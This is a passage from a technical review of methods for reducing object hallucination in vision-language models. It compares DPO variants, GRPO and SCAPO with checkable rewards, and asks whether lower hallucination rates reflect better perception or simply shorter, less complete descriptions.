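| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

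Adding the fine-tuning step roughly halved the rate for both models. The 7B model's coverage was the same with and without the step, so the improvement over DPO alone did not come from describing less. The gap on Object HalBench was similar, at 13.0% with the step and 23.0% without it.

It is less clear that fine-tuning works by making DPO possible. DPO alone lowered the 7B model's rate by 12.1 points, even though the preferred responses were supposedly too unlikely for the model to learn from. The model may have learned mainly from the rejected responses. After fine-tuning, DPO lowered the rate by 11.6 points, a similar drop but a larger share of the remaining errors. The 13B model's results fit the theory better, since DPO lowered its rate by 4.3 points without fine-tuning and 8.6 points after it.

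Fine-tuning alone also lowered the hallucination rate and raised coverage. Yu and colleagues had found that hallucination increased when they fine-tuned a model on long descriptions that GPT-4V wrote from scratch. Here, much of the training text was the model's own writing with small corrections. This difference supports keeping training data close to what the model itself would write, independently of the argument about KL divergence.

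The sentence weights in the DPO step look wrong. Yang and colleagues say that they concentrate the updates on erroneous sentences, but their appendix gives the highest weight, 2.5, to fully correct sentences and the lowest, 1.0, to completely false ones. Removing these weights and a similar set for image errors raised the 7B model's AMBER rate by only one point.

### Are 4,800 samples better than 16,000?

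OPA-DPO had lower hallucination rates than RLAIF-V on two benchmarks and used 4,800 samples, compared with the 16,000 that Yang and colleagues list for RLAIF-V. Its rate was 4.6 points lower on AMBER and 3.0 points lower on Object HalBench, where the difference is nine responses out of 300. The abstract gives larger figures, 13.26% and 5.39%, because they are these gaps divided by the untrained model's rates.

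RLAIF-V had a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, 38% against OPA-DPO's 45%. It also covered more of the objects in AMBER's images, 50.4% against 47.9%, so OPA-DPO's lead there may be partly because it lists fewer objects. In one published example, a man sits on concrete steps looking at his phone, and OPA-DPO's description leaves out the phone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models are slightly conservative and omit uncertain details.

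The sample counts aren't equivalent either. RLAIF-V's labelling had already selected the responses that OPA-DPO used as reference answers, and GPT-4V then corrected the model's own text, so each sample contains more supervision than an ordinary preference pair. The lead on Object HalBench may also be fragile, since *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) lists both methods at 8.6%.

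### Does DPO use the picture at all?

Suppose that in most preference pairs for kitchen photographs, the losing description mentions a person who isn't there. The policy can lower its loss by mentioning people less often in all kitchens, including those with people in them. It would then have learned a rule about text that ignores the images. This shortcut doesn't work if the same description, such as "the clock reads 11:20", wins for one photograph and loses for another, because the text alone can't predict the winner.

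In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether the images in preference data make a difference. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small multimodal model, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, a dataset of responses from 12 models. Then they repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have been slightly better.

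The test covers one small model and one benchmark of 96 questions. Training with the images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on the 0-to-6 scale, so there was little gain to lose by removing them. The responses also came from 12 models and vary in style, which gives a policy many cues in the text for identifying the preferred one. The experiment shows that DPO can gain as much from such pairs without the images, but not that it ignores images in every dataset.

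Standard RLHF shares this weakness. Its reward model learns from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so it can pick up the same shortcuts, as LLaVA-RLHF's did with response length. Reinforcement learning has an advantage only if the reward uses other information about the image, such as captions or known answers.

### Pairing the true image with an altered one

mDPO, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps the response fixed and changes the picture. Split $x$ into the image $m$ and the text prompt $q$, and let $m'$ be an altered image. The added loss is

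$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m', q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m', q)}\right)$$

A policy change that does not depend on the image raises both ratios equally and does not change this loss. To lower the loss, the policy has to make the response more probable with the true image than with the altered one.

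Another term, the anchor, is $-\log \sigma(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w))$. It discourages training from lowering the probability of the preferred response, a known risk of plain DPO. Its gradient has the same direction as that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, which makes it similar to OPA-DPO's extra step. The gradient's weight shrinks as the response becomes more likely.

| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench: responses with a false object |
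|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO with the anchor | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with altered images | 48% | 34.3% |
| DPO with both (mDPO) | 42% | 27.0% |

The image term helped more than the anchor, and using both worked best. The drop from 44.3% to 27.0% amounts to about 52 responses, too many to be noise. But Bunny's coverage on AMBER fell from 75.6% before training to 67.4%, so part of the gain may come from mentioning less of what is in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench rate fell from 54.7% to 35.7%, while its coverage rose slightly.

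About half of mDPO's lead over DPO in the MMHal-Bench score came from 12 questions that assume something false about the picture. The average score on these questions was 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Rejecting a false assumption requires checking the image, so a model that neglects the image should do worst on such questions.

The results depend on how researchers alter the image. With an unrelated photograph as $m'$, the Object HalBench rate was 40.7%, no better than without the image term. A random crop of up to 20% of the image worked best, though the wording leaves it unclear whether the altered image keeps or loses that much. If a random crop leaves the clock intact, a statement about the time is still true of the altered image, but the training loss lowers its probability anyway.

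### Finer text losses and edited images

*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combines the image term with two finer losses on the text. One gives extra weight to changed segments, much like RLHF-V's dense DPO, and the other compares the policy with the reference model token by token. *CHiP* creates the altered image by adding noise, and trains on about 5,000 pairs from the RLHF-V dataset.

| Training of LLaVA-1.6-7B | Object HalBench: responses with a false object |
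|---|---|
| None | 14.1% |
| DPO | 11.0% |
| DPO with altered images | 9.8% |
| DPO with segment and token terms | 9.2% |
| All terms (CHiP) | 4.9% |

Neither addition did much alone, but together they more than halved DPO's rate. The gap between DPO and DPO with altered images is about four responses, much smaller than the effect in Bunny. Coverage on AMBER fell from 61.0% to 57.8% with the full method. Fu and colleagues also found that an unrelated photograph (10.9%) and a black image (9.4%) both worked badly as the altered image. A model can distinguish either from the original without using details.

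In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) make the altered image much harder to distinguish from the original. One model plans a small edit, an image editor carries it out, and a model checks the result. In the kitchen example, the edit might move the clock's hands from 11:20 to 3:00 and change nothing else. "The clock reads 11:20" is then the preferred answer for the original image and the rejected answer for the edited copy, and "3:00" is the reverse. The pipeline produced 19,453 usable edits from about 21,400 examples.

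Deng and colleagues also object to the mathematics of mDPO. The constant $Z$ cancels only if both sides of a pair share the same image and prompt. When the images differ, a term $\beta \log \big(Z(m,q)/Z(m',q)\big)$ remains, and mDPO leaves it out. If that term is a fixed number for each pair, omitting it changes how strongly and how long the loss pushes on the pair, but not the direction. To measure the harm, Deng and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a loss that swaps images. The swapping loss scored 0.56 to 1.97 points lower, but the two losses also differ in what they contrast, so the missing term may not be the reason.

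Their solution puts both images into one prompt and specifies which one the model should answer about. The two competing responses then share an input, so $Z$ cancels. Because users normally supply one image, the method also trains with ordinary single-image DPO and adds a term to carry over what the model learns from the comparison. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the average over five benchmarks was 60.4 for DPO, 62.0 for mDPO and 63.4 for the new method, all trained on the edited images. On LLaVA-OneVision, the three scores were much closer, at 66.1, 66.2 and 66.8.

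Better altered images may matter about as much as better losses on some models. On LLaVA-OneVision, switching from generated images to edited ones raised plain DPO's score by 1.1 points, more than the new loss added on top. Removing the anchor lowered the score by 2.2 points, the largest drop in the ablation. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's accuracy on AMBER's questions about relations fell from 74.5% before training to 70.5% after. Only 828 of the edits concerned relations.

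### Building the image into the pairs

Nam and Jeong keep the DPO loss unchanged and try to make the preference pairs both on-policy and dependent on the image. Their method, ViPSy, has the model describe a photograph several times, and an image generator turns each description into a new picture. A much larger multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the photograph, lists the objects they share, and merges the lists into a single hint.

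If one description mentions a person who isn't in the photograph, its picture will contain one too, so comparing the picture with the photograph should keep the person out of the hint. An omission is harder to repair because if no description mentions the clock, a clock will appear in the new pictures only by chance.

The original model then writes new descriptions with the hint in its prompt, and the larger model picks the best and worst as a preference pair. DPO leaves the hint out of the prompt, so the model has to learn to do without it. The model's responses may be less probable without the hint, so the pairs are only approximately on-policy.

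For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 51.3% to 4.0%, and the share of AMBER descriptions with a false object fell from 36.8% to 9.6%. The best earlier method in the comparison, SENTINEL, reached 5.3% and 13.6%. The main results leave out coverage, so they don't show whether the model mentions fewer of the objects in an image. But scores also rose on three general vision tests, which caution alone would not explain. The larger model is a far stronger labeller than those most earlier methods used, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hint contributes.

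### How many stages come back?

The repairs add back some of the work that DPO removed. The last column gives the number of image-response combinations the policy has to process for each training example.

| Method | Work before training | Training stages | Combinations per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Collect pairs | 1 | 2 |
| mDPO | Collect pairs, crop images | 1 | 3 |
| CHiP | Collect pairs, add noise to images | 1 | 3 |
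| OPA-DPO | Sample responses, correct them | 2 | 5 |
| Deng and colleagues | Collect pairs, plan edits, edit images, check them | 1 | 8 |
| ViPSy | Sample descriptions, generate images, compare, merge the lists, sample again, judge | 1 | 2 |

OPA-DPO has two training stages, the same number as the standard recipe after initial fine-tuning, which trains a reward model and then runs PPO. It also requires sampling, but before training rather than during it. OPA-DPO is still easier to run than PPO because only the policy and the reference model have to be in memory during training, and researchers can inspect the data before they use it. But, as with human corrections, the whole pipeline may have to be repeated for a new model.

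The extra terms also bring back the need for tuning. OPA-DPO, by Yang and colleagues, includes an image term like mDPO's, with a weight of 0.2. When they raised the weight to 1.0 on the 7B model, the share of AMBER descriptions with a false object fell from 11.6% to 9.3%, but coverage dropped to 43.5%, and 20.8% of the descriptions repeated themselves without ending.

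## Does online reinforcement learning with checkable rewards do better?

Online reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just written, so it can penalize new mistakes as they appear. In LLaVA-RLHF, the weak point was the reward model, which missed hallucinations and needed hand-tuned corrections for length. But many questions about images have a known answer, so a short program can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the known one. This checkable (or verifiable) reward needs no extra network, and fluent wording can't raise it.

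### How GRPO works

Most recent work combines these rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO trains a value model to predict how well a response will score. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of several attempts at the same prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt.
2. A program or a model gives each response a score $r_i$.
3. The advantage of each response is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

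$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. The policy makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with the same kind of clipping as PPO.

*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) explains that every token in a response gets the same advantage. The version in *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) adds a reward for correct format to the reward for a correct answer, and keeps the KL penalty against the fine-tuned model.

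Suppose the policy answers "What time does the clock show?" eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

If all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that answers correctly 90% of the time will produce such a group 43% of the time. Developers therefore select prompts of medium difficulty. *InternVL3.5* keeps those that the model answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba prepared data for the reasoning stage of its Qwen3-VL model family by discarding every image question that an early version got wrong 16 times out of 16. GRPO,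 like PPO, can't teach an answer that the model never gives, so discarding these questions saves computing time, but it also removes the ones that expose the model's worst blind spots.

### Nine true sentences and one false one

Giving a whole response a single advantage works well for a one-word answer but poorly for a long description. Suppose the policy writes eight descriptions of ten sentences each, and only one description contains a false sentence. If each false sentence lowers the score by one, the flawed description has an advantage of −2.65. GRPO applies this advantage to all ten sentences. If they are equally long, 90% of the penalty falls on the nine true sentences.

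The reverse can also happen. If the other seven descriptions had three false sentences each, the one with a single false sentence would be the best in the group, with an advantage of +2.65. GRPO would then make that description more probable, including its false sentence.

Over many samples, some of these misplaced rewards and penalties cancel out, because the same true sentence appears in both good and bad descriptions. The main effect is then slower learning. A score that only counts errors has a more lasting effect, because the policy can improve its score by writing less.

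In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this effect in practice and tried to remove it. They changed both the annotations the reward is based on and how training assigns the reward to words.

### A list of what is in each image

Ordinary object annotations list what an image contains but rarely what it lacks. If a description mentions a kettle and the annotations don't, the kettle may be invented or the annotator may have left it out. Long and colleagues built DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence), a dataset that removes this uncertainty for a fixed vocabulary of 160 object labels. It marks every label as present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO images, giving 800,000 entries. On average, 10.75 objects are present per image.

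The researchers took the vocabulary from the model's descriptions, keeping objects that it mentioned often and that a viewer could verify by eye. GPT-5.5 grouped the candidate words, and the researchers edited the result. They also listed 894 words and phrases that refer to these objects. Qwen3.6-27B, a multimodal model, then judged each label for each image. When its answers for a label were inconsistent, the researchers wrote more detailed instructions and ran that label again.

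People checked 30 random images per label and repeated the process until a new sample contained no errors. Even then, the true error rate could be close to 10%. Nearly half of the labels are also present in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images, so a random sample of 30 will often contain no image with the object, and then the check can't show whether the labeller recognizes it.

During training, scoring a description only requires looking up its words in this table. On average, the list covers 5.1 objects in each of the model's descriptions, compared with 2.7 for COCO's own labels.

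### A separate reward for each part of a sentence

The training method is called SCAPO, for Subsentence-level Credit Assignment for on-Policy Optimization. It divides each response into parts of sentences and scores them one at a time. For part $j$ of response $i$, let $n^{\text{hal}}$ be the number of listed objects that are not in the image, $n^{\text{new}}$ the number of true objects mentioned for the first time, and $n^{\text{rep}}$ the number of true objects that the response has already mentioned. The reward is

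$$r_{i,j} = \begin{cases} -r_h\,\lambda_h(n^{\text{hal}}) & \text{if } n^{\text{hal}} > 0 \\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if the part names no listed object} \\ r_g\,\lambda_g(n^{\text{new}}) + r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n^{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the experiments, $r_h = r_g = 1$, $r_{\text{rep}} = 0$ and $r_{\text{reg}} = 0.1$, and both $\lambda$ functions are $\min(n, 1)$. The rule then comes down to four cases:

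- −1 if the part mentions any false object
- +1 if it mentions at least one new true object and no false one
- 0 if it only repeats true objects
- −0.1 if it mentions no listed object

Every token in that part gets this reward directly as its advantage, without comparison to the rest of the group. Training then uses PPO's clipped objective, with a small KL penalty and no value model.

The kitchen descriptions show what the rule can detect, assuming the list includes these objects and the text splits up as shown in the table.

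| Part of the description | Objects found | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: "A kitchen with a table and two chairs drawn up to it" | table, chair | +1 |
| A: "There is a bowl on the table" | bowl, table (repeated) | +1 |
| A: "and the clock on the wall reads 3:00" | clock | +1 |
| B: "A kitchen with a table" | table | +1 |
| B: "two chairs and a bowl" | chair, bowl | +1 |
| B: "A person is sitting at the table" | person (false), table | −1 |

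The penalty for the invented person applies only to the sentence that mentions it. The sentence with the wrong time still gets the full reward, because there is a clock in the image. A description with five chairs, or with the bowl under the table, would also get the full reward. Clock readings, counts and relations can't be checked against a fixed list of objects.

The coefficients also determine how sure the model should be before it mentions an object. If an object has a probability $p$ of being in the image, mentioning it gives an expected reward of $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. A phrase with no listed object gets −0.1. Mentioning the object therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above 0.45, so the reward encourages guesses with $p$ between 0.45 and 0.5, which are more likely to be wrong than right.

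### The comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B

Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SCAPO and with several earlier methods. They measured descriptions with a combined score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage. If $h$ is the share of mentioned objects that are false and $c$ is coverage,

$$\text{score} = \frac{2(1-h)\,c}{(1-h)+c}$$

A model whose answers contain almost nothing gets a low score, even if all of it is true. DAPO and Dr. GRPO in the table are variants of GRPO that change how much long responses count, among other things.

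| Training | AMBER: combined score | AMBER: yes/no accuracy | COCO images with the 160 labels: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 83.9 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 82.9 | 66.5 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 85.4 | 53.9 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 83.8 | 51.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 83.1 | 33.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 84.1 | 47.4 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 87.4 | 78.7 |

Online training alone did not help. GRPO and its two variants used the same annotations as SCAPO but scored below the untrained model. If GRPO's share of false objects was no higher than the untrained model's, its score implies that coverage on AMBER fell from 64% to about 54%. In a separate test on detailed descriptions, a language model counted 41.6 individual facts for the untrained model, 31.7 for GRPO and 24.3 for DAPO. SCAPO's count was roughly the same as the untrained model's.

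DPO produced the second-best descriptions, but its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell by 12 points. It also lost 5.6 points on PhD, another set of questions designed to expose hallucinations. Testing only the descriptions would have missed both drops.

SCAPO's gain on AMBER came almost entirely from coverage, which rose from 64.0% to 73.2%. The share of named objects that were false hardly changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. The descriptions were therefore better after training but contained slightly more false objects, about 3.7 for every 100 objects in the images, compared with 3.3 before. On MMHal-Bench, which gives better evidence of fewer hallucinations, the rate fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a drop of six answers out of 96.

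SCAPO's training added only half a point to the yes/no result. The trained model described the image before answering and used its description as extra context, and the untrained model reached 86.9% when it did the same.

Long and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, so the set-up is consistent, but they were tuning methods that compete with their own. The GRPO runs used SCAPO's settings where possible, and the paper does not specify their reward. The DPO-type methods learned from pairs that Qwen3.6-27B had labelled, without the refined object list. SCAPO's ranking above DPO therefore reflects differences in labels as well as algorithms.

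The labels seem to matter a good deal. With COCO's ordinary annotations, SCAPO reached 66.1% coverage and 4.6% false objects on AMBER, for a combined score of 78.1, barely above DPO's. The denser list provided most of the improvement.

The contribution of the separate rewards is harder to judge. When Long and colleagues rewarded whole responses for a low share of false objects, that share fell to 4%, but coverage collapsed. When they rewarded the combined score instead, coverage rose, but the share of false objects also rose, to 17%. They attribute both results to the shared advantage, but the combined score itself could explain part of the second. At the untrained model's starting point on these labels (11.8% false objects and 50.5% coverage), one point of coverage raises the score about three times as much as one point of accuracy. A reward for whole responses with a heavier penalty for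 false objects might have done better, but Long and colleagues report no such test.

Giving repeated true objects less reward than new ones mattered most in SCAPO's reward rule. When both earned the same, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 37.5% instead of 33.3%, a difference of four answers, or two thirds of SCAPO's six-answer gain. Letting true objects offset false ones within the same part left the rate at 33.3%, and removing the penalty for parts without objects added one hallucinated answer. SCAPO had a smaller benefit for a newer model, Qwen3-VL, raising its AMBER score from 76.0 to 78.8. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same after training.

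### What released models use

The technical reports for three open model families describe a sequence of methods after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Preference training on fixed data | Online reinforcement learning | Source of the online reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | A loss based on DPO, about 200,000 pairs | GSPO, about 70,000 prompts | Known answers |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | DPO on pairs with AI-checked claims | GRPO | Known answers and a reward model trained on human preferences |
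| Qwen3-VL | None described | SAPO on about 30,000 prompts, then a general stage | Rules, programs and models acting as judges |

GSPO and SAPO are related to GRPO. GSPO clips the change in probability for a whole response instead of for each token. Unlike LLaVA-RLHF's recipe, none of the three recipes has people rank the new model's responses. Human preferences still have some influence through MiniCPM-V's reward model.

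The gains from each stage of *InternVL3.5* show why developers combine the stages. The following figures are averages over seven reasoning and mathematics benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training after fine-tuning | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| Fixed preference pairs | about 300 | 56.3 |
| Online, one pass | about 5,500 | 57.3 |
| Online, two passes | about 11,000 | 58.2 |
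| Fixed pairs, then one pass online | about 5,800 | 60.3 |

The preference stage produced almost three quarters of the gain from one online pass, with about 5% of the GPU hours. Its GPU hours look especially low because the team reused responses it had already collected. These results are about reasoning, so they don't show which stage reduces hallucination.

*MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) treats reasoning and hallucination separately. For reasoning, the GRPO reward combines an answer check, a format check, a repetition penalty and half the reward model's standardized score. This stage has no KL penalty, so it needs no reference model. To reduce hallucination, the developers use RLAIF-V's claim checking and DPO, now for videos as well as images.

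The finished MiniCPM-V model mentioned objects that weren't in the image in 9.3% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, compared with 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It hallucinated in 19.4% of its MMHal-Bench answers, compared with 31.6%. The developers credit the RLAIF-V stage for these lower rates. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two models differ in many other ways, and MiniCPM-V used its reasoning mode while Qwen2.5-VL-7B has none.

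Qwen3-VL uses online training for perception too. Its second reinforcement learning stage includes image descriptions, text recognition and clock reading. The developers also use difficult clocks and counting questions with surprising answers to correct false expectations that the model learned during fine-tuning. A program can check these answers because each question has one right answer. In a free description, however, a person or another system must first find the statement about the clock before a program can check it.

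The reinforcement learning stage can use far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning. *LoopVL* (2026) reports 16.81 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, followed by 6 million tokens of visual reinforcement learning.

### Where a learned judge is still needed

Programs work well for scoring answers of a few words. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* reports that its rules score such answers correctly 98% of the time. For longer answers, where units or phrasing may vary, it uses a probability-based score instead of rules.

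Open-ended answers still need a model to judge them. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, large Qwen models compare each response with a reference answer and score it for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and style. These judges are general instruction-following models, unlike the reward model in standard RLHF, which is trained on rankings. MiniCPM-V's reward model is trained on human preferences, but it proved unreliable on long chains of reasoning, and the developers now give it only the final answer.

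Combining exact matching with a learned reward model may work best even when the answer is known. *BaseReward* (2025) compared three rewards for multimodal reinforcement learning: exact matching, a learned reward model, and a hybrid that checks for an exact match first. The hybrid gave the largest improvements. Exact matching alone gives no credit to a correct answer in unexpected words, and it can't rank answers that don't match.

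A correct final answer can also be a poor guide to the quality of the whole response. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, sampled 32 responses per prompt from a Qwen3-VL model and built preference pairs in two ways. Training on pairs based only on the outcome lowered the model's average on three tests of diagrams, charts and reasoning from 81.1 to 75.8. Training on pairs based on a detailed checklist for each image raised it to 82.7. The experiment used DPO, so it doesn't show that online training with outcome rewards would also lower scores.

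### What moves into the checker

Checkable rewards largely solve the problem of label ambiguity for questions with one short answer. An error rate of 2% is far below the 17% or so implied by people's inconsistent rankings. For descriptions, whoever writes the checker's instructions has to make the difficult decisions. Long and colleagues had to write more than a page of rules to separate chairs from benches. A stadium seat counts as a chair, a church pew as a bench and a sofa as neither. An object too small or blurred to identify with confidence counts as absent, so a model that correctly mentions it loses a point. Everyone's labels now follow the same rules, but somebody still had to choose those rules and decide that one false object cancels out one true one.

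The improvement in sample efficiency comes from reusing labels. A human ranking applies only to the two responses being compared, while an object list can be used to score any number of new ones. Over eight passes through the data, SCAPO scored 64 responses per image, or about 320,000 in total, without another human judgement. However, the researchers needed a complete object list for every image and would have to extend the lists for new kinds of images. They acknowledge this extra work.

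Sampling is also an inefficient way to correct mistakes that the model rarely makes. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* makes this point about repetition, formatting errors and mixed languages. Qwen3-VL's developers collected prompts that trigger these faults so that they would occur often enough during training. A hallucination that appears in one description in a thousand would need similar treatment.

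Training is simpler in one respect, because with a program as the reward and no KL penalty, the policy is the only large network left. But SCAPO still has to generate slightly more responses than LLaVA-RLHF did, and the GPU hours for InternVL3.5 show that online training takes much more compute than training on fixed pairs. Someone also has to build and test the checker before training can begin.

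If the checker misses certain errors, training may fail to remove those errors or even encourage them. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable* (2026) reports a hallucination detection rate of 70.0% for an untrained model and 60.0% after ordinary DAPO. A modified version of DAPO that accounts for how hard errors are to verify raised the rate to 77.2%. This is an early result, but it suggests that online training can make the remaining hallucinations harder to spot.

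The checklists that Yu and colleagues use could cover more than a list of objects. One for the kitchen might include the time on the clock, the number of chairs and the position of the bowl, each weighted from 1 to 3. A model judges every item three times and takes the median score. But models also write the checklists, sometimes without a trusted human answer, so if a model misreads the clock, every response could be scored against the wrong time. Yu and colleagues combine checklists from several models to reduce this risk. They have used the scores only to select pairs for DPO, and name GRPO as a next step.

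## Do lower hallucination rates mean better perception?

Several of the methods described so far lowered both hallucination and coverage, so their models may have learned to describe less rather than to perceive objects more accurately. Suppose a photograph contains ten objects. One model names ten, of which eight are in the photograph, and another names five, all correct. The second model has a lower hallucination rate, but it identifies three fewer of the objects in the photograph.

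| | Ten objects named, two wrong | Five objects named, none wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 0% |
| Coverage | 80% | 50% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage) | 80% | 67% |

Both columns could come from the same model. If both errors are among the last five of the ten objects in its description, keeping only the first five lowers the hallucination rate from 20% to zero without changing the model's perception.

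Models' descriptions tend to get less accurate as they get longer. *Hal-Eval* (2024) reports that every model it tested, including GPT-4V, hallucinated more in long responses. According to *Less is More* (2024), models can learn to match the length of their training examples, and so keep writing after they have described everything they can make out. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) notes that the per-caption hallucination rate can hide large differences between models when captions are long.

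The same problem affects comparisons between models. On Object HalBench, 7.5% of object mentions were false for Yu and colleagues' RLHF-V and 7.3% for GPT-4V, but GPT-4V named about twice as many objects.

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) examined six methods that reduce hallucination by changing how a model generates text, without retraining it. On LLaVA-NeXT, hallucination and coverage rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. However, each correlation seems to rest on only seven points (the original model and six modified versions), and two of the methods preserved coverage on CHAIR. The methods also rarely helped on MMStar, a test whose questions require looking at the image. Fine-grained perception improved by more than one point in only two of 18 combinations of method and model. Fazli and colleagues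 did not test preference-trained models.

### Four trained models and one that stops early

Lee (2026) did test them in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, using four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. RLAIF-V learned from AI-checked claims, CHAIR-DPO from a reward based on CHAIR, CSR from the model's own scores, and HA-DPO from pairs of accurate and hallucinated responses. Each model described 500 COCO photographs in detail.

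| Model | False objects among mentions | Coverage | Kinds of object per description | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.39% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.49% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four models hallucinate less, but they also cover less of the image. RLAIF-V's descriptions are slightly longer than the original model's, yet they name one fewer kind of object. This is consistent with its length filter, which balanced the number of words but not the number of claims.

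None of the four had a significantly higher F1 than the original model, either on these photographs or on a second set of 500. But F1 sets a fixed trade-off between errors and omissions, and some users would accept more omissions to get fewer errors. Lee therefore compared the models at equal coverage.

To do this, Lee made the original model stop earlier. A language model ends its response by choosing an end token, which competes with ordinary words at every step. Lee added a constant $b$ to that token's score. The model always took the highest-scoring token, so the result is its usual description, cut off at the first step where

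$$\log p(\text{end}) + b \;\ge\; \log p(\text{best other token})$$

The text before the cut stays the same. Larger values of $b$ cut the descriptions sooner, so one set of descriptions is enough to measure the original model's hallucination rate at a range of lower coverages.

Let $H_0$ be the original model's hallucination rate, $H$ the trained model's, and $S$ the original model's rate after stopping has lowered its coverage to the trained model's. Then

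$$\text{share reproduced} = \frac{H_0 - S}{H_0 - H}, \qquad \text{gain left at equal coverage} = S - H$$

RLAIF-V's training lowered the hallucination rate by 11.0 points, from 14.39% to 3.39%. Stopping the original model at RLAIF-V's coverage lowers the rate to about 7.65%, which reproduces 61% of that reduction and leaves a gap of 4.3 points. Lee chose $b$ on half of the photographs and measured the effect on the other half, so the match does not depend on quirks of the test images.

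| Model | Share reproduced, first COCO set | Share reproduced, second COCO set | Share reproduced, AMBER | Points left on the two COCO sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61% | 58% | 20% | 4.3 and 5.0 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77% | 61% | 64% | 2.4 and 4.6 |
| CSR | 86% | 74% | 103% | 1.3 and 2.5 |
| HA-DPO | too uncertain | too uncertain | too uncertain | none measurable |

For three of the models, early stopping reproduced 58% to 86% of the gain on COCO photographs. RLAIF-V did much better on AMBER, where its coverage fell only from 51.8% to 50.0% and most of its gain remained at equal coverage. HA-DPO's original gain was so small that its shares have very wide margins of error.

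Comparing descriptions of equal length would have missed most of this effect. When Lee instead stopped the original model at each trained model's word count, it reproduced at most 24% of the gain, because the trained models still write long descriptions.

Some of the remaining difference in hallucination rates at equal coverage may come from repetition. CHAIR counts every mention, so a model can lower its rate by repeatedly naming an object that is in the image. At equal coverage, CSR makes 6.2 object mentions per description and the shortened original makes 4.3. Multiplying by their error rates gives 0.34 false mentions per description for CSR and 0.29 for the original, so CSR's advantage disappears. RLAIF-V's advantage is more robust, since 14.8% of its descriptions contain a false object, compared with 22.4% for the original model at the same coverage.

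### Why writing more doesn't bring the objects back

Early stopping matches much of the trained models' gain, but the models didn't simply learn to stop sooner. If they had, making them continue should restore the missing objects. Lee tested this by lowering the end token's score.

RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2%, 9% and 4% of their lost coverage on COCO before many descriptions ran into the length limit. CHAIR-DPO's descriptions grew from 78 to 117 words, but the average number of kinds of object per description rose only from 2.06 to 2.13. Across the three models, 94% to 96% of the added mentions repeated something already in the description. For example, RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake after already mentioning the people and the cake.

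The missing objects would normally have appeared earlier in the description. Training changed which objects the models mention, and by the end of the description the models are apparently most likely to continue commenting on the same scene. Lee did not ask the models what else was in the picture, which might have recovered more of the missing objects.

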